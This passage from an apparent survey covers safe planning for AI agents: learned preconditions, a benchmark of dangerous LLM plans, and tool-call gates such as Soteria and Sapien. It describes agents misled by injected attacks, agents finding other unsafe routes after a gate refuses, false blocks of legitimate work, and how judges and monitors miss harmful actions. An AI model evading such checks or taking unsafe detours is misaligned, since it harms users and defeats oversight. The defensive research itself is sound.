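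The list of goals may still be incomplete, and an agent that takes extra steps to protect the listed goals may do more damage to unlisted ones. The planner also tests each goal separately. If two colleagues each need the last 10 GB on a disk, either goal can be met, but not both. The method assumes that nothing else changes while the agent is acting. If colleagues are editing files at the same time, an agent that tries to keep the final state close to the initial one has a reason to undo their work.

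Finally, all three objectives depend on which fluents the model includes. Klassen and McIlraith compare their problem to the qualification problem, since in both a program has to fill in what nobody stated. They also acknowledge that if the goal does not mention a vase, the model may be unable to represent that the vase is broken. Likewise, a model without a fluent for the payroll program cannot represent a side effect on it.

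### Keeping every condition that has held so far

An agent can also learn preconditions from records of actions that worked. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider agents that cannot afford a failed action, such as tiny robots that deliver drugs inside the body. Such an agent has no action model and may not experiment. It has only records of successful plans, with the complete state before and after each action. From these it builds a cautious model:

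```
Pre(a) = every fact that held before a in all the records
Eff(a) = every fact that a changed in at least one record
```

Facts here include negative ones, such as that a file is not in use. Suppose an administrator has deleted three files, and the records show five properties of each file just before its deletion.

| File | On disk | Backed up | In use by another program | Deleted at night | Over 1 GB |
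|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Draft | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Photos | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

After the first record, the agent may delete a file only if it is on the disk, backed up, not in use and over 1 GB, and only at night. The second record removes the condition about the time of day and the third removes the one about size, so the agent may now delete any file that is on the disk, backed up and not in use. It learned the last two conditions from a careful administrator's deletions, without being told about backups or other programs. A similar record of emptied folders would have kept it from emptying Archive.

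Stern and Juba prove that a model learned in this way is safe, meaning that whenever the model allows an action, the agent can perform it and the result is the state the model predicts. Every real precondition held in all the records, since otherwise the action would have failed, so the learned preconditions include it. The agent may have missed an effect that never changed anything in the records. But then the resulting fact already held before the action every time, so it is also a learned precondition, and the predicted state is still correct.

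This guarantee covers only whether an action can be carried out, so an action that meets it may still do harm. Suppose a fourth record shows the administrator successfully deleting a file called Scratch, which had no backup. The agent then drops the condition about backups. The only real precondition of deleting a file is that it exists, and with enough varied records the agent will learn exactly that. If one deletion in a hundred involves a file without a backup, the chance that the condition survives 300 records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More data make the agent more capable but also remove the precautions it had picked up by accident. Designers could leave out the records of deletions that people later regretted, but somebody would have to identify them, and some losses go unnoticed for months.

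The agent pays for its caution by sometimes finding no plan where one exists. Stern and Juba work out how many records it needs to keep this rare. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and d the largest number of values a variable can have. Then

m ≥ (2 ln d) |A| / ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

recorded plans are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the agent fails on at most a share ε of new tasks of the same kind. For five actions, 20 yes-or-no variables and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3,800 plans.

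In practice, a few records may be enough. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, let an agent apply what it learns about one object to all objects of the same type, as in the example with the three files. On twelve standard planning problems, the agent learned the real action model from at most two recorded plans. They also prove that no other safe model consistent with the same records allows more plans. To use more plans, an agent therefore needs more records or has to risk a failure.

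Their method assumes that the agent sees the complete state and that actions have no conditional effects. The second assumption excludes weak qualifications, such as the move command that overwrites files when the destination folder is missing. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents a method that learns such effects through exploration. For irreversible actions, an agent would have to explore in a simulation or on a copy of the disk. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) contrasts safe models with "complete" ones, which allow every plan that would work but may also allow plans that fail. A planner that relies on a complete model has the same weakness as the lenient rule for preconditions.

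### Asking a language model to recognise dangers

A person who reads that a folder is in use will usually hesitate before emptying it, even if no rule forbids it. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, so they might have enough common sense to recognise dangers that nobody listed. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of these models with a benchmark called DESPITE.

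In one of their examples, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can put the knife on the table, or it can open a drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer. Both plans reach the goal, but the first leaves the knife within the child's reach. The benchmark represents this danger as a conditional effect. Each dangerous action a has a danger condition c and an increment δ, and a counter d starts at zero:

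```
d after a = d before a + δ    if c holds when the agent performs a
            d before a        otherwise
```

A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the counter d is still zero at the end. The language model receives the actions with their ordinary preconditions and effects, the goal, and the initial state, which includes the fact that a child is near the table. It does not receive d or the danger conditions, so it has to infer that the child matters. A program then checks the plan against the hidden conditions, whereas several earlier benchmarks relied on another language model's judgment.

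Zhang and colleagues used a language model to generate the 12,279 tasks in DESPITE from household planning problems, American hospital records of injuries, and a database of social norms. An automatic check rejected 46% of the 33,728 tasks generated, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. The dangers include physical ones, such as burns and spills, and what they call normative ones, such as invading somebody's privacy or interrupting a church service. In a typical task, a plan takes about five actions, and the safe plan takes one more than the dangerous one. A planner that minimised the number of actions would therefore usually choose the dangerous plan.

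They use four measures:

- Feasibility is the share of tasks for which the plan can be carried out and reaches the goal.
- Safety is the share for which the plan also triggers no danger.
- Safety precision is the share of feasible plans that are safe.
- Safety intention is the share of all plans that trigger no danger, whether or not they are feasible. To compute it, the program makes each action's preconditions true before simulating the action.

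The main results come from 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult, so they do not show how often plans are dangerous in ordinary use. Five models produced feasible plans for more than 90% of these tasks:

| Model | Feasibility | Safety precision | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
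| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner. It failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plans were dangerous for 28.3% of the tasks. GPT-5 was the safest, though nearly one in five of its feasible plans triggered a danger.

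Larger models were much better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues compared 18 models with published sizes, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rose by about 27 percentage points and safety intention by 4.5. Between Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41% to 52%. If the trend continued, a model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match GPT-5's safety intention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods matter more than size, although companies have not published enough about their methods to show which ones help.

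The measure may make the smallest models look better at avoiding danger than they are. It counts a plan as avoiding danger even if the plan does too little to cause any harm, or is made up of actions that do not exist, which the program skips. Part of the smallest models' 40% may therefore come from incompetence, and larger models may have improved more than the figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues inspected 50 plans by hand, and in every case their judgement of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger agreed with the measure. This only partly removes the doubt, because 50 plans spread over all the models include few from the weakest.

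GPT-5 planned safely in 87% of the tasks with physical dangers but only 64% of those with normative ones. Physical dangers, such as a hot pan or a wet floor, usually appear in the state, whereas social expectations often go unstated. Irrelevant actions also make planning less safe. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 unnecessary actions to 50 tasks, the average safety of seven models fell by 18.6 percentage points. A real file agent has many commands that are irrelevant to any particular task, so it may plan less safely than it would on a benchmark without them.

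The benchmark also gives the models more help than the payroll example would, because the state always includes the fact that makes an action dangerous and the model only has to recognise its importance. A language model might think to ask whether any program uses Archive even if the state does not mention it, but these tasks do not test that.

The figures are a poor guide to how current models would score, because Zhang and colleagues accessed the commercial models in November 2025 and developers have released stronger ones since. But they show that a model can plan almost perfectly and still overlook many dangers, so a newer model's planning ability is not evidence of its safety.

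### Training a model with a plan checker

Since training seems to matter more than size, one option is to train language models specifically for safe planning. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SafeGen-LLM* with small open models and four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, loading a ferry, carrying objects with grippers, and tightening nuts with spanners. They write safety rules for each domain as PDDL3 constraints, for example that nothing may ever be on top of a fragile block.

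The model first learns to imitate correct plans produced by a conventional planner and approved by a checking program. In the second stage, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes its own plans and receives a reward from the checking program. The program ranks plans from worst to best as those it cannot read, those that break a safety rule, those with an action whose precondition fails, those that miss the goal, and those that succeed. A plan that breaks a safety rule earns more the further it gets before the first violation, but always less than a plan that follows the rules and fails. Fan and colleagues measure this progress against the length of a reference plan, so that the model cannot raise its reward by writing shorter plans.

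For each domain they used 500 problems in each stage and another 50 for testing. The results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, were:

| Domain | Success before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Safety violations at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 2% | 70% | 88% | 0% |
| Ferry | 0% | 86% | 96% | 0% |
| Grippers | 2% | 92% | 98% | 2% |
| Spanners | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

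GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model without this training, succeeded on 18% of the block problems, 20% of the ferry problems and 94% of the gripper problems. When Fan and colleagues described the problems in ordinary language instead of PDDL3, the trained model still succeeded on 84% on average, down from 95.5%, while safety violations rose from 0.5% to 4%. Adding a program that checks each plan and prompts the model to try again after an error raised average success from 95.5% to 97.5%.

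These are good results, but the training addresses a different problem from DESPITE. The safety rules are part of the input, so the model learns to obey rules that somebody has written. The test problems were new but came from the same four domains as the training problems, so the tests do not show whether the model would obey rules in an unfamiliar domain. In the payroll example, nobody has written a rule about folders that other programs read, so the checker would approve the plan to empty Archive and the training would reward it.

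The two approaches could be combined. Each DESPITE task comes with a safe plan, a dangerous plan and a record of which action causes the danger, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using these for training. A checker could then penalise a model for dangers that its instructions leave out, so the model would have to learn to recognise them. Neither group has tested this. People would still have to describe the dangers in the training tasks, but the model might then recognise similar dangers in tasks where nobody has listed them.

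## Precondition checks around language-model agents

The DESPITE tests showed that a language model can produce a plan that works and still overlook a danger in it. Designers can guard against this by placing a gate between the model and its tools. The gate tests an action's preconditions much as a classical planner does, but it works however the agent chose the action, so it can block a bad step even when the plan is flawed.

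### One delete command at the gate

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions such as Delete or Backup. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, and the program that runs the agent executes the call and returns the result to the model. If there is a gate, it first compares each call with a record of the current state, then runs the call, refuses it, or replaces it with another.

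Suppose a user asks for more disk space and the model proposes to delete the file Report. Under the designers' rule, a file can be deleted only if it has a verified copy and has not changed since that copy was verified.

| Proposed call | What the record contains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete(Report) | A copy exists, but there is no result from comparing it with the file | Refuse, and tell the model that Report has no verified copy |
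| Verify(Report) | Report is on the disk and has a copy | Run, and record that the copy matches and when Report last changed |
| Delete(Report) | The copy matches, and Report has not changed since | Run, and record the deletion |

The gate could instead have replaced the first call with one that moves Report to a holding folder. The agent can reverse that move, but the move frees no space.

Like the lunar rover's knowledge state, the record should come only from observations and tool results, not from claims by the model or the user. *Reason Less, Verify More* includes a test in which an airline customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents handled the case correctly in all 16 runs when a gate read the booking from the database, but in at most one run of 16 without a gate.

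Designers also have to decide what happens if the gate crashes. The airline gates let the call through, so that a bug in a gate would not stop legitimate work. Blocking the call is safer for irreversible deletions, though a bug will then block every deletion until somebody fixes it.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate of this kind can enforce. The result depends on a few definitions:

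- A trace is the sequence of actions that have taken effect. A refused call leaves nothing in it.
- A policy is the set of endless traces that the designers permit.
- A bad prefix is a finite trace that no continuation can bring back within the policy. Every other finite trace is a good prefix.
- A policy is a safety property if every forbidden trace has a bad prefix, so that each violation shows after finitely many actions.
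- A gate is sound if no forbidden trace can happen, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is transparent if it never refuses or changes anything as long as the agent proposes a permitted trace.

The gate may consult a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, which Ray writes as Π, and the theorem assumes that the answers are correct. The gate also has limited memory in the form of a register automaton, a program with a fixed number of internal states, a fixed number of places to store data, and counters, such as one for each payee.

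If a policy permits at least one trace, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent for it if and only if the policy is a safety property and a register automaton that consults Π can recognise the policy's good prefixes (Theorem 1).

A daily spending cap, such as a limit of 100 euros to any one person, meets both conditions. The gate tracks how much the agent has sent each person that day and allows a payment only if the new total would be at most 100 euros. It allows a payment of 60 euros, refuses a further 50 because the total would be 110, and then allows 40. Every violation of the cap can be detected at the payment that exceeds it.

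A transparent gate cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. However long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the confirmation may still come, so the rule has no bad prefixes. The gate has to let the payment through, because a payment followed by a confirmation is permitted. If the agent then keeps acting forever without confirming, the rule is broken and the gate cannot undo the payment. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would enforce the rule, but a gate has to allow or block the payment immediately.

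One half of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the automaton on the trace so far and refuses any action that would produce a bad prefix. The gate is sound because every resulting trace has only good prefixes. It never interferes with a permitted trace, since all of that trace's prefixes are good.

For the other half, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace x₁, x₂, ... has no bad prefix. Let the agent propose its actions in order. At every step t, some permitted trace also begins with x₁ to xₜ, and transparency requires the gate to allow xₜ when the agent is following that trace. The history, the proposal and the facts are the same in both cases, so the gate makes the same decision. It therefore allows the whole forbidden trace, which contradicts soundness. So the policy must be a safety property. The gate itself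 serves as the recogniser, because it passes a finite sequence without interfering exactly when that sequence is a good prefix.

Ray's written proof has a gap here. Its definition of soundness rules out only bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound for the rule about confirmations. The argument works under the definition above, which requires a sound gate to prevent every forbidden trace, and the payment example makes sense only under that definition.

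The theorem also leaves out events that the gate cannot refuse. In Ray's model, the facts depend only on the agent's past actions and the proposed one, so the model does not include a colleague's edit to Report or the passage of time. If a rule required the agent to confirm each payment within a day, a violation would show in a finite history, but the gate could not prevent it because it cannot keep the deadline from passing.

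A typing error can produce a rule that never applies, so a designer may also want to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray shows that no program can decide this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. The question is decidable for caps, quotas and similar rules, whose counters only go up and are each compared with a fixed number, though the known method may take exponential time.

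### The facts that the gate consults

The theorem leaves the choice of Π to the designers, so the qualification problem returns if they omit a relevant fact. Suppose Π contains, for every folder, the fact that all its files have verified copies, but nothing about which programs read the folder. The check then gives the same result for Temp and Archive, although emptying Archive stops the payroll program. A gate could still enforce a rule that forbids emptying Archive by name, but only somebody who knew about the payroll program would write it. Without that rule, the gate is sound and transparent for its policy but lets the agent empty Archive, which delays salaries.

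A fact in Π can also be wrong. If a damaged copy is recorded as matching, the gate allows the deletion, and the theorem doesn't cover the loss because it assumes the facts are correct. Some facts are hard to establish. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the list exactly, but a person or a model has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and may get it wrong. Ray therefore says that "certified" does not mean universal safety.

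Designers could add to Π the very broad fact that the proposed action would cause no unexpected harm. Like ¬Ab, this fact covers every danger in principle, but someone or something must tell the gate whether it holds. A second language model can do this by reading the proposed call and estimating how dangerous it is, but it makes two kinds of mistake.

### False blocks and misses

A miss is a harmful action that the gate allows, and a false block is a harmless action that it refuses. Suppose a judge rates every proposed deletion as low, medium or high risk, and tests have produced these (invented) figures:

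| Rating | Share of harmful deletions | Share of harmless deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 70% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 10% |

If the gate blocks only deletions rated high, it misses 20% of harmful deletions and blocks 10% of harmless ones. If it also blocks those rated medium, it misses 5% and blocks 30%. To limit misses to 10%, the gate can block every deletion rated high and a random two thirds of those rated medium, which blocks about 23% of harmless deletions. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics implies that no other rule based on these ratings can block fewer harmless deletions at that miss rate. Ray concludes that combining or rewording checks does not help unless they bring in new information. For example, a list of the programs that have recently opened a folder could help a judge that otherwise has only the folder's name.

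If one in a hundred proposed deletions is harmful, even a check that misses only 5% of harmful deletions has about a 39% chance of letting at least one through in 1,000 proposals, assuming its errors are independent.

Designers can set the threshold from examples of harmful actions so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. Ray uses a method for this that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it assumes that future harmful proposals resemble the examples, and it may block everything. Ray tried it with 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them harmful. At a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything because the sample was too small. With n harmful examples, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) without blocking everything, and each half of the data contained only 17 or 18, which puts that limit above 5%. At a target of 10%,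 one judge missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The test used short instructions, not tool calls with their context, so these figures are a weak guide to how a gate would perform in use.

Tests on stored examples also leave out what the agent does after a refusal. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a refusal, one stops and the other proposes a new harmful action. Data from ungated runs cannot distinguish them, yet the gate must refuse the second system more often to keep it safe.

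Ray tested this with a small model running 949 tasks, each of which also contained an attempt to mislead the agent:

| | No gate | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | none | 12% | 78% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The lenient judge's improvement was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 29 attempts succeeded only without the lenient gate and 22 only with it. Some of those 22 successes may be due to random variation between runs, but Ray takes such cases as proof that refusals change what an agent does next.

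Ray's rule for a single decision takes this into account. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, λ the cost of the harm, w the cost of blocking a harmless action, and Γ the extra cost to expect later on if the gate refuses. The gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Suppose p is 1%, losing the file would waste 2,400 minutes, and a needless refusal would waste 10. The left side is then 24 − 9.9 = 14.1 minutes. If the agent moves on after a refusal, Γ is zero and the gate should block the deletion. If a refusal usually leads to a 20-minute detour, the gate should allow it. For an irreplaceable file, λ is so large that the detour hardly matters.

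### Who writes the conditions

Gates differ in where their conditions come from. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses contracts for each tool and rules for a whole domain, such as an airline's bookings. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write new rules for every task. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* are short, hand-written programs.

| | Soteria | Sapien | Hand-written gates |
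|---|---|---|---|
| What the gate checks | Each tool's contract, and rules about the order and content of calls | Whether the call comes next in a permitted sequence and has permitted arguments | Cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it |
| Who writes the conditions | A language model drafts them and people correct them | A language model, from the user's request and the tools' documentation | People |
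| What is proved | Every path through a fully verified plan obeys the rules, if the contracts are accurate | No theorem about safety; a program enforces the generated rules | No theorem; the same call and database always give the same decision |

### Soteria

A Soteria contract states what must hold before a tool runs and what the tool then guarantees. The domain rules are logical formulas about the sequence of calls. An airline rule requires the agent to confirm that no flight in a reservation has departed before it cancels the reservation. For the file agent, a rule of the same form would be:

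```
For every call d to Delete there is a call v to Verify such that
    v comes before d,  v.file = d.file,  and  v.result = true
```

A rule that requires a check v at some point before an action d has the same weakness as the sometime-before constraint in PDDL3, because a check from last month satisfies it even if the agent has rewritten the file since. A designer can also require that no call between v and d changes the file, but this covers only changes the agent made through its tools.

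Before acting, the model writes a plan as a small program with branches. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. During execution, a monitor also tests each call, because the model may depart from its plan or may never have produced a fully verified one. If a tool's output violates its contract, the agent stops.

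The monitor does more than the plan to prevent rule violations. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unverified plan, 10 times with a verified plan, and never with the monitor added. Verified plans help with obligations that a gate cannot enforce, such as reading a file back after writing it, because the verifier can require this step on every path that completes the task.

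He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks and found no violations with Soteria. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, where the last two columns count only tasks completed without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | Completed, no checks | Completed within the rules, no checks | Completed within the rules, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
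| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict. The airline and retail results support this, but in the last row the agent completed fewer tasks overall with Soteria than without it. Soteria's advantage also varies by model. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning attempts, the agent completed 50.8% of tasks within the rules with Soteria and 48.0% with a simpler rule checker, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

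The design almost guaranteed that the test would find no violations, since it counted breaches of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. Writing the formulas took a few hours for each set of tasks, and He and colleagues corrected some and added others while auditing the results. Those revisions were sensible, but they mean that the first list was incomplete, and the test would not reveal a danger missing from the final one.

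### Sapien

Fixed rules suit an airline's booking agent, but not an assistant that may get any request. Sending money is right if the user has asked for a refund and wrong if the user wanted a summary of the inbox. Sapien therefore has a language model write a policy for each request before the agent starts. This model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so text the agent reads later cannot influence the policy, unless the request refers to instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list.

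A policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. If the user asks the agent to back up Report and then delete it, the policy might be:

```
( backup(file="Report") . verify(file="Report")@checks )+
    . delete(file=PREDICATE(may_delete))

def may_delete(file):
    return file == "Report" and checks[-1].result == "match"
```

The dot means "followed by", and the plus sign means the agent may repeat the backup and the check. The name `checks` stores the results, and the deletion may run only if the latest result is a match.

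Sapien blocks every action that the policy does not permit, so it handles unexpected dangerous actions better than a list of prohibitions does. Here it would block clearing the backup or emptying Archive, although no rule mentions either. The protection depends on how specific the request is. If the user asks only for 50 GB of free space, the generated policy may well permit emptying Archive, and again no condition would mention the payroll program.

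The generating model can also produce a policy that does not match the request. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that GPT-4o produced well-formed PDDL for 96.1% of the planning problems in one benchmark, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. GPT-4o is an old model and planning problems are not safety rules, so the error rate for Sapien's policies is probably lower. But Tiffany and colleagues do not prove that a policy reflects what the user wants. They call this an informal "invariant" and also assume that the tools behave as documented.

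The security test assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the agent, and checks whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office and banking tasks, the policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 such cases, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the tool lists ruled out 32.4%.

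More than 80% of the remaining cases on both benchmarks depended on the meaning of a text, such as whether a summary is faithful, so a fixed rule cannot decide them. Sapien can put such questions to a language model, but the test assumes that any model reading untrusted text gives the wrong answer. This makes the test stricter than most, though it still counts only the goals its designers thought of.

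False blocks were less common than one might expect. Agents using Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without it. Some failures happened because the policy's author had not seen the data. In one, the request named the "London Luxury Hotel" but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so the gate refused a legitimate call. A model that writes conditions in advance will sometimes omit one that would have prevented harm and sometimes write a mistaken one that blocks useful work. Sapien also increased the average task time on Toolathlon from 548 to 679 seconds.

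### Four hand-written gates

In the airline test, the booking system carries out any well-formed request, including those that the airline's rules forbid. Without added checks, 78% of GPT-4o mini's observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message. Adding four simple checks, called gates, raised the agent's task completion rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second experiment on the same 50 tasks with new random seeds, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. So the gain is not due to luck in the runs, but the experiments don't show how the gates would do on tasks that the gates' designers had not seen.

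Most of the gain came from the cancellation gate. Judged against the correct solution of each task, all 161 of its refusals were right, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 were. Both gates are deterministic, so a fixed program can produce false blocks as readily as a fallible judge if its condition is written wrongly, and it will repeat the mistake every time.

The gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. In one such retail test, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64 with the gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a faulty gate that refused corrected requests.

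### What refusals cost

When a check refuses an action, it prevents only that action and leaves the task unfinished. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies, call the resulting loss the "verifier tax". Their main evidence is a single study of agents that handle customers' transactions. Checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to reach the same result. The reviewers say the finding needs independent replication.

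The word "tax" is a little misleading for this measure, because a gate can reduce safe successes only through false blocks. A gate that never makes a false block steps in only when the agent is about to break a rule, and a run in which the agent breaks a rule doesn't count as a safe success anyway. Such a gate can lower the share of tasks completed, but not the share completed safely. Low safe success under a good gate is therefore mostly due to the agent.

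How much precondition checks reduce task success therefore depends largely on what happens after a refusal. On Toolathlon, agents using Sapien got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals, because most refusals blocked the one change that the task required, and there was no other way to make it. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly refused the same kind of request, and the agent failed all five runs.

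Agents do better when they have a permitted way forward. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that steers the model to a permitted call while the model is still writing a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's rate of following the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The file agent's gate can do something similar by naming Verify(Report) when it blocks Delete(Report). If the copy is bad and no other drive is available, the agent has no permitted way to delete the file, so it should stop and tell the user that the disk is still full.
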